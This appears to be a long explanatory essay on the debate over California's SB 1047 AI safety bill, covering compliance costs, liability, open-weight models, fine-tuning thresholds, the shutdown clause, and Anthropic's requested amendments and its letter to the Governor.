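Opponents argued that complying with the bill would cost developers too much. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, a group of them warned that following safety guidance from several sources and paying fees to the Frontier Model Division would be slow and expensive. They expected businesses to leave California and fewer startups to form. The letter was about an early version of the bill. The August amendments resolved much of this concern by removing the division that the fees would have funded and requiring developers to "consider" outside guidance rather than follow it.

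Under the final text, a startup below the cost thresholds for training and fine-tuning had no duties as a developer, apart from some whistleblower rules. One commenter on Aaronson's post worried that large companies could use the law to impose heavy legal fees on smaller rivals by disputing whether a model was covered. But only the Attorney General could sue over a developer's safety duties, so a competitor could not have brought such a case. The developer also made its own reasonable estimate of the cost, using average market prices for cloud computing.

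The large labs would have had to do substantial work on their SSPs, tests, audits and incident reports. If this work cost $5 million a year, it would add about 3 percent to the cost of a $150 million training run. Delay might have cost more, since a lab that found a dangerous ability would have had to deal with it before release. But the bill was intended to cause that delay, and a lab with good test results would have avoided it.

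Legal uncertainty was a better objection. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its SSP, how the SSP compared with those of similar developers, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these was conclusive, so a company's lawyers could not have promised that a given set of precautions would be enough.

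But they could not promise that under existing law either. Mowshowitz argued that a company whose carelessness led to a disaster would already be sued, probably lose, and perhaps owe enormous punitive damages. He thought SB 1047 mainly added transparency, because outsiders could see a developer's plan and test results before anything went wrong. The final text kept the percentage caps on fines and now allowed fines only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. It did not cap damages, and the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order a careless developer to change its practices before any harm occurred.

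Aaronson thought that anyone who found the idea of dangerous AI ridiculous shouldn't worry about liability that mattered only after a disaster. A commenter named Neil replied that developers would have to write their plans in advance, and that courts would later judge them by those plans. He thought the safest legal strategy would then be to copy everyone else, so a flaw in the shared plan would make every company fail in the same way.

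This is one of the better objections to the bill. The final text gave it some basis by telling courts to compare each developer's SSP with those of its peers, and publication would have made the plans easier to copy. But publication would also have let outside researchers look for the flaw, which they cannot do when companies keep their plans private. Courts would also have weighed the quality of the plan itself, so having the same bad plan as everyone else would not have guaranteed a successful defense.

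### Overreach and later regulation

Some opponents were concerned less with what SB 1047 required than with what might follow. They feared that once legislators accepted that people worried about catastrophe deserve a say, those people would keep asking for more until they had killed the industry. This was the only version of the case against the bill that made sense to Aaronson, but he answered that it would count against any AI regulation. That is a good reply to an AI safety supporter, who wants some regulation. It is less persuasive to someone who accepts narrow rules but doesn't trust California's government to keep them narrow.

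The only real reason the text of SB 1047 gave to worry about political misuse was the catch-all at the end of its list of critical harms. A governor furious about a fake political image might claim that the catch-all covered it. But to win a case, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the image was comparable to mass casualties or $500 million of damage, which seems very unlikely. It was more plausible that officials would pressure companies through guidance, since companies often follow advice they are free to ignore.

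A similar dispute arose over information. In a discussion of *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant imagined a popular teaching tool whose maker becomes liable because one student uses it to build a weapon. Another pointed out that the bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, including from smaller AI models, whether or not they already knew it. This exclusion protects a tool that explains textbook chemistry, but whether it covers hard-to-find facts in specialist journals is debatable.

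The bill also limited how far officials could extend it on their own. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds with the approval of a nine-member board, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from adjustments for inflation. Mowshowitz expected a 10^26-operation training run to cost less than $100 million by then. If so, the bill's $100 million minimum would already have excluded such a run, and the agency could have exempted some models by raising the compute threshold but could not have covered more by lowering it. A future legislature could have passed a harsher law with or without SB 1047.

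The last worry was that a clumsy first law would discredit later and better ones. If SB 1047 had produced useless paperwork or a foolish lawsuit against a harmless model, opponents could have cited it for years. Someone who thought the serious danger was still some way off might therefore have preferred to wait for a better bill.

Nothing in the text could rule that out, though the August amendments made the most embarrassing outcomes less likely by removing the uniform price lists and the threat of perjury charges. Aaronson doubted that waiting would produce anything better, because Wiener had already consulted widely and revised the bill in response, and the legislature could improve the law later. Mowshowitz thought delay carried the greater risk, because if an AI system caused a disaster while no law was in place, legislators would hurriedly write one that people who disliked SB 1047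 would like far less.

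## Why did open-weight models divide researchers who took AI risk seriously?

Publishing a model's weights gives up most of the controls that SB 1047 relied on, but it also lets outsiders study and build on technology that a few companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Bengio had long supported open source, but he feared a catastrophe and thought the danger of an irreversible mistake justified the bill. Li and several open-source organizations also wanted AI regulated, but they expected the bill to discourage companies from publishing their best models. Most of these critics said little about catastrophe, so the people who feared one were probably less divided than the public argument suggested.

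### What a developer gives up

A company with a closed model runs the model on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can watch for suspicious requests, block a user, add a filter or switch the model off. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer cannot see what people do with these copies, recall them or stop anyone from training away the safeguards.

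Suppose tests show a new model could help someone design a virus. A closed lab might still release it with a filter that blocks questions about viruses. A determined user could remove any filter from an open lab's model, so that lab would have to take the ability out of the model itself or keep the weights private. SB 1047 set the same standard for both labs, but it would have been much harder for the open lab to meet.

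Most people in this dispute said "open source" when they meant open weights. The difference caused some trouble in drafting the bill, which at one stage defined an open-source model as one that people may freely modify and redistribute. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or distribute open software and models, objected that this definition would exclude the many models that developers publish with some legal or technical limits, often for safety.

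### The shutdown clause

On 20 May 2024, Wiener (2024) assured open-source developers in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that their duty to be able to fully shut down a model would end once they released it. The bill the Senate passed the next day did not make this clear.

The 5 June amendment narrowed the shutdown duty but still covered copies held by computing-cluster operators. An operator might therefore still have had to switch off an open model that a startup was running on rented machines. To try to prevent this, the amendment exempted models whose licenses anyone could accept without negotiation. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the exemption was needlessly hard to interpret and did not go far enough.

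The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection rewrote the clause two weeks later. Developers could now build the shutdown into their hardware instead of the model, and they did not have to shut down derivatives outside their control. The committee told the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because downloaded models would not contain a permanent kill switch. One line of the new definition still referred to "a covered model" without specifying who controlled it. The final text, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), removed this ambiguity by adding "controlled by a developer".

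The rules for computing clusters still included a limited kill switch, requiring operators to be able to shut down the machines their largest customers used. This requirement could have affected a company renting thousands of chips, but not a student running a downloaded model on a university computer.

The amendments relieved open developers of a duty they could not have performed, but it remained impossible to switch off a dangerous model once thousands of people had copies.

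### Two fine-tuning cases

SB 1047 had to settle who was responsible for a model after someone else fine-tuned it. Under the final text, the fine-tuner became the responsible developer only if the fine-tuning exceeded both 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in cost.

Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that each company had to cross the threshold by itself. An open model may have received an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, but none of it would count toward the next user's total. Calvin expected the common law to stop companies from splitting one large project among themselves to stay below the threshold.

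The price of computing power determines how many operations a company gets for its money. The bill's main thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million, imply a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. The table uses that price and a lower one of 40 cents for the same number of operations. It assumes that the startup and the larger company each fine-tune a covered model that another developer has released.

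| Spending on fine-tuning | Price per 10^18 operations | Operations | Does the fine-tuner become a developer? | Who is responsible under the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1.00 | 2 × 10^24 | No | Original developer |
| $2 million | $0.40 | 5 × 10^24 | No | Original developer |
| $15 million | $1.00 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No | Original developer |
| $15 million | $0.40 | 3.75 × 10^25 | Yes | Fine-tuner |

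The startup that spends $2 million has no duties as a developer at either price. Someone it harmed could still sue it under ordinary law, which the bill left in place. The original developer should have tested before release what people could do to the model with that much fine-tuning. If it had not taken reasonable care and a disaster followed, the Attorney General could have sought penalties from it.

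A company that spends $15 million on fine-tuning is a harder case than the bill's supporters implied. Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, told members of Congress that responsibility would pass to the fine-tuner once training costs exceeded $10 million, but left out the second condition, a minimum number of operations. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $15 million buys only half the required number, so the original developer remains responsible. The price would have to fall to 50 cents for $15 million to buy enough. Computing prices had been falling quickly, so the problem would probably have shrunk over time.

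Even at the lower price, the original developer would have kept some responsibility. Its safety and security protocol (SSP) would have had to describe how its tests addressed the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a way that might lead to a critical harm.

### Liability for what strangers do

The August amendments also narrowed the harms for which a developer could be liable to those its model had caused or "materially enabled". Calvin said a developer would not be liable if a criminal turned its safe model into a dangerous one but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would ask whether the criminal could have caused the harm anyway.

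This protected a developer well if its model added little to what people could already do. It was less useful to a lab that copied a rival's risky decision, because the bill's exclusion for publicly available information did not count what other covered models revealed. A lab could not have used the exclusion by showing that another company's open frontier model gave the same instructions, although it might still have argued that the harm would have happened without its own release.

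The amendments left in place the restriction that mattered most to open developers, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Unlike the shutdown duty, this ban covered derivatives outside the developer's control. The developer also had to take reasonable care to make derivatives' actions traceable, which is difficult when a stranger can change the model.

A license could not have solved the problem either, because the bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability to users in return for access, according to AGORA's text. A developer would also have had to file a statement of compliance every year for as long as its model remained available to the public. A closed lab can withdraw an old model, but published weights may stay in circulation for decades.

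### Li's op-ed

In *‘The Godmother of AI’*, Li (2024) made the best-known argument that SB 1047 would hurt open models. Li, whose startup had backers who opposed the bill, wrote that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community", because programmers would hesitate to build on software that someone else could delete. She worried especially about universities, where students learn by studying open-weight models and few departments could afford to train a large model. She added that the bill would cover universities too if the government ever gave them enough money to train one.

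Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the shutdown requirement did not apply to open models after they had left the original developer's control. He was right about what the bill was meant to do, and the final text made that clear. Li's fear of deletion had slightly more basis, because the bill still mentioned court-ordered deletion when she wrote, though the August amendments removed the explicit reference. But such an order would have applied to whoever broke the law, and would not have erased the copies on students' computers.

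Li's argument about liability was stronger. She said that SB 1047 would hold the original developer responsible for misuse, and that no developer can predict everything people will do with a model. She did not mention that a developer who took sensible precautions would have met the standard. But no court had yet decided what precautions were sensible for a frontier model that anyone can alter, so a cautious company might have kept its weights private even if its tests had gone well.

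### The objections from Congress

The day after Li's piece appeared, Lofgren made similar arguments in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee (2024) published. She was the committee's senior Democrat. Small companies could use advanced models only because bigger companies gave them away, she wrote, and the natural response to liability would be to stop. As a sign of how companies react to strict rules, she pointed out that Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe. (A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text.)

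In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied on 11 August that Lofgren had described the shutdown clause inaccurately, because the duty applied only while the model was in the developer's possession. This was a good answer on the shutdown clause, but he did not address her argument that liability would discourage companies from publishing.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto the bill, which they thought would bring "very little public safety benefit", as Government Technology reported. Four days later, with the amendments agreed, Lofgren and one of the seven, Anna Eshoo, wrote to the speaker of the Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They praised the new requirement for public reports and no longer mentioned a kill switch, but they still believed that the bill would push developers toward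 closed models.

They also doubted that California could keep a dangerous model away from Californians, since someone in another state could publish it online. A large American lab that did business in California could not have avoided the law by publishing from another state. Lofgren and Eshoo's objection was stronger for foreign developers with no business in California. If one of them had published a model as dangerous as anything the bill covered, Californians could still have downloaded it.

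They proposed instead that the federal government control the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That would make it harder to carry out a model's instructions, whether the model was open or closed. But SB 1047 also covered cyberattacks and harm caused by models acting on their own, neither of which requires laboratory equipment.

Mark Lemley, a law professor, was more measured in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. He thought the amendments had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would still be a significant burden. This seems about right. SB 1047 would have stopped some releases by design, because a lab could not lawfully have published an open model that failed its tests. It would probably have discouraged a few harmless releases too, though nobody offered a good estimate of how many.

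### Who feared a catastrophe and valued openness?

In *Yoshua Bengio*, an essay that replied to Li in *Fortune*, Bengio (2024) described himself as "a lifelong supporter of open source" but did not think openness was always good. He cited an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child pornography. The developer's terms of service forbade this, but the developer could no longer do anything about it. Bengio expected much more capable models to follow, and he wanted their developers to do more before release than forbid misuse in their terms of service.

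SB 1047 would not have covered the model in his example, and the example was far from the kind of disaster the bill listed. But it shows why someone who likes open source might treat the release of a frontier model differently from other software. When a programmer publishes a fix for a flaw in an ordinary program, most users will install it, but a criminal who wants a model's dangerous abilities has no reason to install an update that removes them.

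Bengio welcomed the exception to the shutdown rule as a way for open developers to comply, and he hoped for further amendments. *Fortune* disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange the essay's publication, but Bengio had been warning about AI risk for some time and the views were clearly his own.

It is harder to tell whether Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face took AI risk seriously. They called themselves strong supporters of effective AI regulation and praised CalCompute. They did not say they feared a catastrophe, and one passage suggests they did not expect one. They asked the state to relax its thresholds as AI "proves not to cause 'critical harms'", but did not discuss what it should do if AI did cause them.

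The organizations mainly complained that no developer could promise how strangers would use a general-purpose tool. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that it won't be used to write a ransom note. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a kidnapper could easily write the note by hand, whereas SB 1047 was aimed at models that would give a criminal substantial help. But the organizations were right that "reasonable assurance" was too vague, and a week later Wiener replaced it with "reasonable care". The same amendments also dropped the requirement that developers name specific tests before training began.

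OpenAI acknowledged serious risks from AI, but treated openness as a matter for the federal government. It argued that the choice between open and closed models involves investment rules and export controls, and that the United States might want to share AI with its allies. State legislatures control none of these. This argument doesn't settle whether models should be open.

Fortune (2024) listed Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, with Li among the prominent researchers who opposed the bill. But LeCun and Ng rejected the idea that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* attacked the bill for making the builders of large models potentially liable for what other people did with them. Because LeCun and Ng dismissed the catastrophic risk, they had no need to weigh it against the benefits of openness, so their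 opposition is little evidence of how the two should be balanced.

A later *Open Letter* asking for a veto, with Stoica first among its 228 signatories, also warned that SB 1047 would stifle open-source development. The signatories said they supported evidence-based regulation that would make AI safer. People with very different views about catastrophic risk could agree with that statement, so the letter doesn't show how many of the 228 feared a catastrophe.

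### Does openness spread danger or limit power?

Critics of the bill had two reasons to think open models make the world safer. The first was their value to research. A scientist who has a model's weights can examine its inner workings and repeat other people's tests without asking the company for permission. The coalition letter published by the R Street Institute said that open models had been essential to safety research and to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It predicted that SB 1047 would phase out open models near the frontier, which would leave outside researchers with older and weaker ones to study.

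This matters to anyone who fears a catastrophe, because outside researchers may find a danger that a company has missed or would rather not discuss. But the bill would not have covered models below its thresholds, and the privacy committee noted that the most advanced models of the time used only about a tenth of the computing power needed for coverage. Researchers could have kept studying models of that size. The bill would have hindered their work if the dangerous behavior appeared only in larger models, whose weights would also be the riskiest to publish.

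The second reason was the power of the largest AI companies, which Lofgren and Eshoo feared SB 1047 would entrench. If companies kept their best models closed, everyone else would depend on a few suppliers. A law that applied to only a few companies would also give those companies an opportunity to shape how the state enforced it. To limit their influence over regulators, the bill required the board that approved its regulations to include a member of the open-source community, and it barred board members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. These rules did not address the companies' control of the technology.

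Bengio thought publishing a dangerous model was also an exercise of power, because the company makes a decision for everyone who might suffer the consequences, and nobody can reverse it. He thought the acceptable level of risk should be decided democratically, "not based on the whims of whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident". Under SB 1047, though, the company would still have made the first judgment about its own model. The state could have challenged that judgment in court, but by then the weights might already have been public.

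The two sides could agree that open weights help both researchers and criminals, and still disagree about which effect would be larger for future models. Lofgren relied on a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet. The report was reasonable evidence about existing models. Wiener agreed that those models lacked hazardous capabilities, and thought the next generation would probably lack them too.

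He was concerned about later models. Wiener cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Gandhi cited a study in which GPT-4 was modified into a system that could do some rudimentary hacking, which suggests that testing a model only in its original form can miss what it could do after modification. None of this evidence showed that an open model had contributed to a mass-casualty attack, but it gave some reason to think that the federal agency's advice might not stay sound for long.

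The advice to monitor also works less well for open models than for closed ones. If monitoring uncovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, the company can restrict access the same day. With an open model, the government can stop the next release but cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

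## What did Anthropic ask for, and what did it get?

Anthropic had asked for several of the August changes that helped open-weight developers, such as the $10 million limit on fine-tuning. More fundamentally, it wanted the state to let each company decide what went into its own safety plan, and to step in mainly when a company lied about its plan or when a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener made many of the specific changes Anthropic requested but adopted only part of this broader approach. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without endorsing the bill.

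### What Anthropic accepted

Anthropic (2024) sent its "support if amended" letter on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider the bill before it went to the floor. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, signed the letter.

Dempsey accepted the bill's premise. He wrote that most existing models could not yet cause a catastrophe, but that models in the near future very likely could, either through misuse or by acting destructively on their own. He also wrote that companies lacked enough incentive to manage these risks well and that regulation should provide it. These views put Anthropic much closer to Bengio than to opponents such as Lofgren and Ng.

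Anthropic described the "safety core" of SB 1047 as the idea that every frontier company should have something like a safety and security protocol, tell the public honestly how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. Anthropic already had such a plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each new generation of models for dangerous abilities and adds stronger precautions when a model crosses a set threshold. It had applied the policy to two major product launches, and Dempsey called the work a "reasonable burden" for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

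This is useful evidence about costs, since it comes from a company that would have had to pay them. But Anthropic also had less to lose than some of its competitors, because it had already written its plan and a law would have required companies without one to catch up.

### Why it thought rules in advance were premature

Dempsey was responding to the California Legislature's 3 July text of the bill. That version would have let the Attorney General seek a fine, from 2026, over a safety and security protocol (SSP) that did not give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, even if nobody had been harmed.

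Anthropic thought this kind of enforcement might suit a mature industry, where people know which precautions work, but AI safety researchers were still finding that out. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, yet they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The policy was less than a year old and was the first of its kind that any company had published. Dempsey described such plans as "wet clay". He feared that if a state set standards so early, it would pick the wrong ones and lock the whole industry into them.

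Dempsey's most concrete example was the rule requiring developers to specify their tests before training. Because a training run can last several months, he thought it impractical to describe every later test so precisely at the start.

He also distrusted the proposed Frontier Model Division, because its staff would have had no experience building frontier models and its mandate was broad and vague. The mandate was indeed broad. Besides reviewing companies' certifications, the division would have drafted jury instructions, advised the Legislature on tax credits for open-source developers, and appointed a committee to tell the Governor when AI might justify a state of emergency.

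Anthropic called this approach "prescriptive", which was a bit unfair to the bill. The bill let developers choose their own tests and only required them to "consider" the division's guidance. The better objection was that the bill's effects depended so much on who enforced it, and in 2024 nobody had enforced anything like it.

### Anthropic's alternative

Dempsey proposed instead that the developer of any model costing more than $100 million to train should have to write and publish an SSP, but that the state could not dictate or enforce its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could generally act only to make sure that the company published its SSP and told the truth about following it. If an SSP that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if the catastrophe was a crime that someone else used the model to commit.

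Suppose a lab's plan called for only one afternoon of asking its model about viruses before release. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued as soon as those tests looked inadequate. Under Anthropic's version, the lab would have been safe from a suit as long as it published the plan and followed it. But if a terrorist later used the model to make a weapon, a court would have asked whether better testing was normal practice and whether the poor testing had helped the attack happen. If so, the lab would have had to pay for some of the damage. Anthropic expected managers to foresee this and test properly.

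The detailed list of changes included one further exception, which would have let the Attorney General sue over an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. But Anthropic wanted the state to stay out of disputes about whether ordinary precautions were good enough.

Shared liability needs some justification, because courts don't normally blame a manufacturer for what a criminal does with its product. Dempsey gave the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack, which the laptop's maker could not realistically have stopped. He argued that an AI developer can train its model to refuse, and so has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The argument was notable coming from an AI company, since Ng and other opponents of the bill had argued that responsibility for misuse should fall on the user.

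Anthropic hoped its version would also appeal to companies that doubted the danger, because they could choose not to guard against risks they did not believe in, though they would risk liability if they were wrong. AI safety supporters disagreed about whether that threat would make such companies careful enough.

Anthropic promised its support only if Wiener made all the changes. If the committee adopted only some of them, the company said it "may or may not" support the result.

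### What changed in August

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that Wiener had proposed. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the California Legislature's final text.

| Subject | What Anthropic asked for | What the final text contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it, and let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models | No division, but the agency would issue guidance, write binding audit rules and revise the computing thresholds | Mostly granted |
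| Pre-harm suits | Allow them only over a missing, unpublished or ignored SSP, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophic risk | Main fines only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders available for any violation | Partly granted |
| Uniform pricing | Remove it | Removed | Granted |
| Cloud customer checks | Remove them | Kept | Refused |
| Whistleblower scope | Protect direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the SSP | Wider protection kept, but contractors no longer need their own complaint channels | Mostly refused |
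| Incident reporting | Extend the deadline from 72 hours to 15 days | 72 hours | Refused |
| Perjury | Remove it | Removed | Granted |
| Fine-tuning threshold | $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Both $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations | Mostly granted |
| Deletion of weights | Allow the developer to keep a few highly secure copies | No mention of deletion, but courts could order any relief they thought appropriate | Partly granted |

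Wiener restricted pre-harm fines more than Anthropic had asked him to. The company had been willing to let the state penalize a developer that never wrote an SSP or lied about its SSP. Under the final text, the Attorney General could not have sought the bill's large fines for either offense unless it caused harm or created an imminent threat.

However, the amendments loosened the bill's limits on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. The California Legislature's July text let a court issue one only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text dropped that condition, so on paper the Attorney General could seek an injunction over any violation at any time. Calvin, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, presented this as a simplification that brought SB 1047 closer to ordinary California law. He wrote that courts already grant injunctions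 only against conduct that threatens irreparable injury, so they would have remained hard to get.

The audit requirements also became stricter. Under the July version, outside audits would have started in 2028, and the division would only have published advice on how to conduct them. The final text moved the start to 2026 and let the Government Operations Agency write binding rules for auditors. Anthropic had not mentioned audits in its July letter. It had sought amendments to make the bill less prescriptive, but the process also gave it a new set of rules to worry about.

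The final text and Anthropic's formula set the same dollar limit on fine-tuning for a model that cost $100 million, but different limits for more expensive models. Suppose another company spends $40 million fine-tuning a model that originally cost $500 million, at $1 per 10^18 operations. Under the final text, that company exceeds both the $10 million limit and the computing limit, so it takes on a developer's duties. Under Anthropic's formula, the dollar limit would have been $50 million, so the original developer would have remained responsible. Anthropic was likely to be an original developer, so its formula could have left it with more responsibility, though it also wanted liability to reflect shared fault.

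Anthropic had complained that the bill's whistleblower rules would burden every contractor of a large developer, from data labelers to food vendors. Wiener amended the bill so that contractors could rely on the developer's own process for anonymous complaints and did not have to send notices to their staff. But contractors still could not punish employees for reporting concerns to the state, even about a model that broke no law. Anthropic thought such broad protection could lead to leaks of trade secrets and complaints that had little to do with catastrophe.

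Anthropic did better on its smaller requests. A developer would publish a redacted SSP instead of filing everything with a new agency. The quality of the SSP would count when a court decided whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Wiener also changed the July text, which seemed to forbid anyone to use a model before the developer had assessed it. That might have prevented outside testers from helping with the assessment. Developers no longer had to specify their tests before training, but they still had to record them before release in enough detail for others to repeat them.

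Anthropic wanted to remove the vague catch-all at the end of the list of critical harms, but it stayed in the bill. Anthropic also wanted the list to exclude authorized military and intelligence operations. The final text made a narrower exception, for cases where the bill's requirements would strictly conflict with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### Half or three-quarters?

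Anthropic judged the amended bill to be "halfway" between the July text and its own proposal. Mowshowitz thought the changes went further than that. In *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* (2024), he counted three major requests granted in full, two mostly granted and one refused, which was to remove checks on cloud customers. Of the minor requests, he counted five granted, three partly granted and one refused. Weighting the requests by importance, he estimated that Anthropic got at least 75 percent of what it asked for.

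That seems about right as a count of requests, but "halfway" is easier to defend as a description of how the bill would have worked. Anthropic had wanted the state to leave the content of an SSP alone until something went wrong. The final text still required every developer to take reasonable care from the start and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and it started the mandatory audits two years earlier. Wiener kept these rules but greatly reduced the penalties for breaking them before a disaster.

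Not all the changes came from Anthropic. Wiener told reporters that the amendments took the company's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described them as a response to various groups, including Anthropic. Calvin attributed the end of uniform pricing to complaints from startups as well as larger companies. Mozilla and its allies had also objected to "reasonable assurance", the standard that Wiener replaced. Anthropic was probably the most influential critic, because it was the only leading lab offering support in return for changes, but nobody has published a record of the negotiations that would show which changes it caused.

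### The letter to Newsom

Anthropic (2024) sent the Governor a letter on 21 August, this time signed by Amodei. He called the bill "substantially improved" and thought its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he added that Anthropic was "not certain of this" and that parts of the bill still seemed worrying or unclear.

Amodei gave three reasons for the favorable judgment. First, SB 1047 would have required companies to have an SSP and be honest about it, which he considered a major improvement with very little downside. Some companies still had no SSP, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. Second, the bill made clear that a developer might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, and tied that responsibility to the quality of its SSP. Third, it gave companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing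 risk as well as in making their models more capable.

Amodei, whose company the bill would have regulated, thought companies like Anthropic could manage the compliance work. He wrote that the amendments had greatly reduced Anthropic's fear that the bill would hold back innovation.

Amodei's main remaining worry was that state control might return through the audits. The Government Operations Agency could not force developers to follow its safety guidance, but it could set binding rules for the auditors, who would check whether developers met their duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. Although developers did not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, they had to publish the report with redactions and send a copy to the Attorney General, who could have used it to seek a court order. Amodei didn't expect needless enforcement, but he thought the wording allowed it.

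On this reading, an auditor has to decide whether a lab took reasonable care, and so must form some opinion about whether its precautions were good enough. Amodei's account of the audits therefore fits the text better than the comparison to an accounting firm's work that Hendrycks made in the earlier argument about Gray Swan.

The other remaining power was the injunction. Amodei called it much narrower than the earlier pre-harm enforcement, but still a possible "vector for overreach". The enforcement provisions as a whole were indeed much narrower. He also listed the requests on cloud customers, incident reports and whistleblowers that Wiener had refused. He expected the resulting burdens to be manageable if the state was sensible, and he urged officials not to use the law for unrelated purposes. Fortune likewise reported that Anthropic remained wary of broad enforcement and extensive reporting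 requirements.

In the rest of the letter, Amodei discussed AI regulation in general. He thought serious misuse might become possible within one to three years, so some regulation was urgent. But he also thought the field was changing so fast that detailed rules might not make sense for another two or three years. He said this "genuinely difficult dilemma" helped explain why experts disagreed about SB 1047. He proposed adaptable regulation, which could require a company to have a safety process without specifying what it must contain.

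He did not think publishing plans would be enough, because a company could announce very weak precautions and suffer nothing worse than public disapproval. Liability, insurance rules or private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes could create stronger incentives. He accepted that the federal government might be best placed to handle national security risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, which set Anthropic apart from OpenAI.

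### Was it an endorsement?

News outlets described Anthropic's position differently. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024) and Reuters' *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* were the same wire story under different headlines. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* reported that the company had "announced its support", while a Bloomberg journalist wrote that it voiced support but stopped short of a full endorsement.

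In the August letter, Amodei wrote that he hoped to inform Newsom's decision, but he did not endorse the bill or ask the Governor to sign it. He discussed what should happen if it became law and what California should do whether or not it did. Anthropic had declared a formal position in the subject line of its July letter, "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", but chose not to declare one in August, when the subject line gave only the bill's number and Wiener's name.

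Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, shared the letter online and commented that it "isn't an endorsement but rather a view of the costs and benefits", as Maginative's *Anthropic Signals Cautious Support for California's AI Bill* reported. Anthropic used plainer language a year later, when it announced that it was "endorsing" SB 53 and encouraged California to pass it.

Anthropic's refusal to endorse the bill was consistent with its July offer. It had promised its support if Wiener made all the amendments it requested, but he had not made them all. The text was also still changing, which was a small practical reason for caution. The California Legislature's list of versions shows amended texts on 19 and 22 August, so the bill changed again the day after Amodei wrote.

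Still, the headlines were understandable, because a company that thinks a bill will probably do more good than harm would usually want it passed. "Cautious support" is a fair summary of the letter's reasoning, though not of Anthropic's formal position. Mowshowitz thought the letter's details were more favorable than its introduction and would have suited a full endorsement. He also quoted the journalist Garrison Lovely, who thought the letter might decide the bill's fate because it undermined opponents' predictions of disaster.

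Some opponents treated it as support anyway. One called for a boycott of Anthropic in a post that more than 600,000 people saw. Garry Tan of Y Combinator warned the company that its customers would notice how "decelerationist" (eager to slow AI down) it was. So Anthropic took much of the abuse an endorsement would have brought, but the bill's supporters could not tell Newsom that a leading lab wanted him to sign it.

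### The opposition that remained

In the last part of his letter, Amodei argued that one of the worst things that could happen to AI safety was for people to associate it with burdensome or illogical rules, so a law should impose only the burdens it needs. He thought SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated this issue until very late in the process".

There is good evidence that the early drafts contained unnecessary burdens, most obviously the uniform price list, which stayed in the bill until August. From the New World, a newsletter that strongly opposed the bill, complained that the changes should have come in April. It suggested that Wiener had held them back to create a sense of momentum, and compared the amended bill to "nuking" Silicon Valley twice instead of three times.

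Removing burdens of this kind won over very few opponents, which suggests that they were not the main cause of the opposition. Eight California Democrats in the House asked for a veto on the day of the amendments. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. Meta would not discuss the amendments. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had said the week before that SB 1047 was "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

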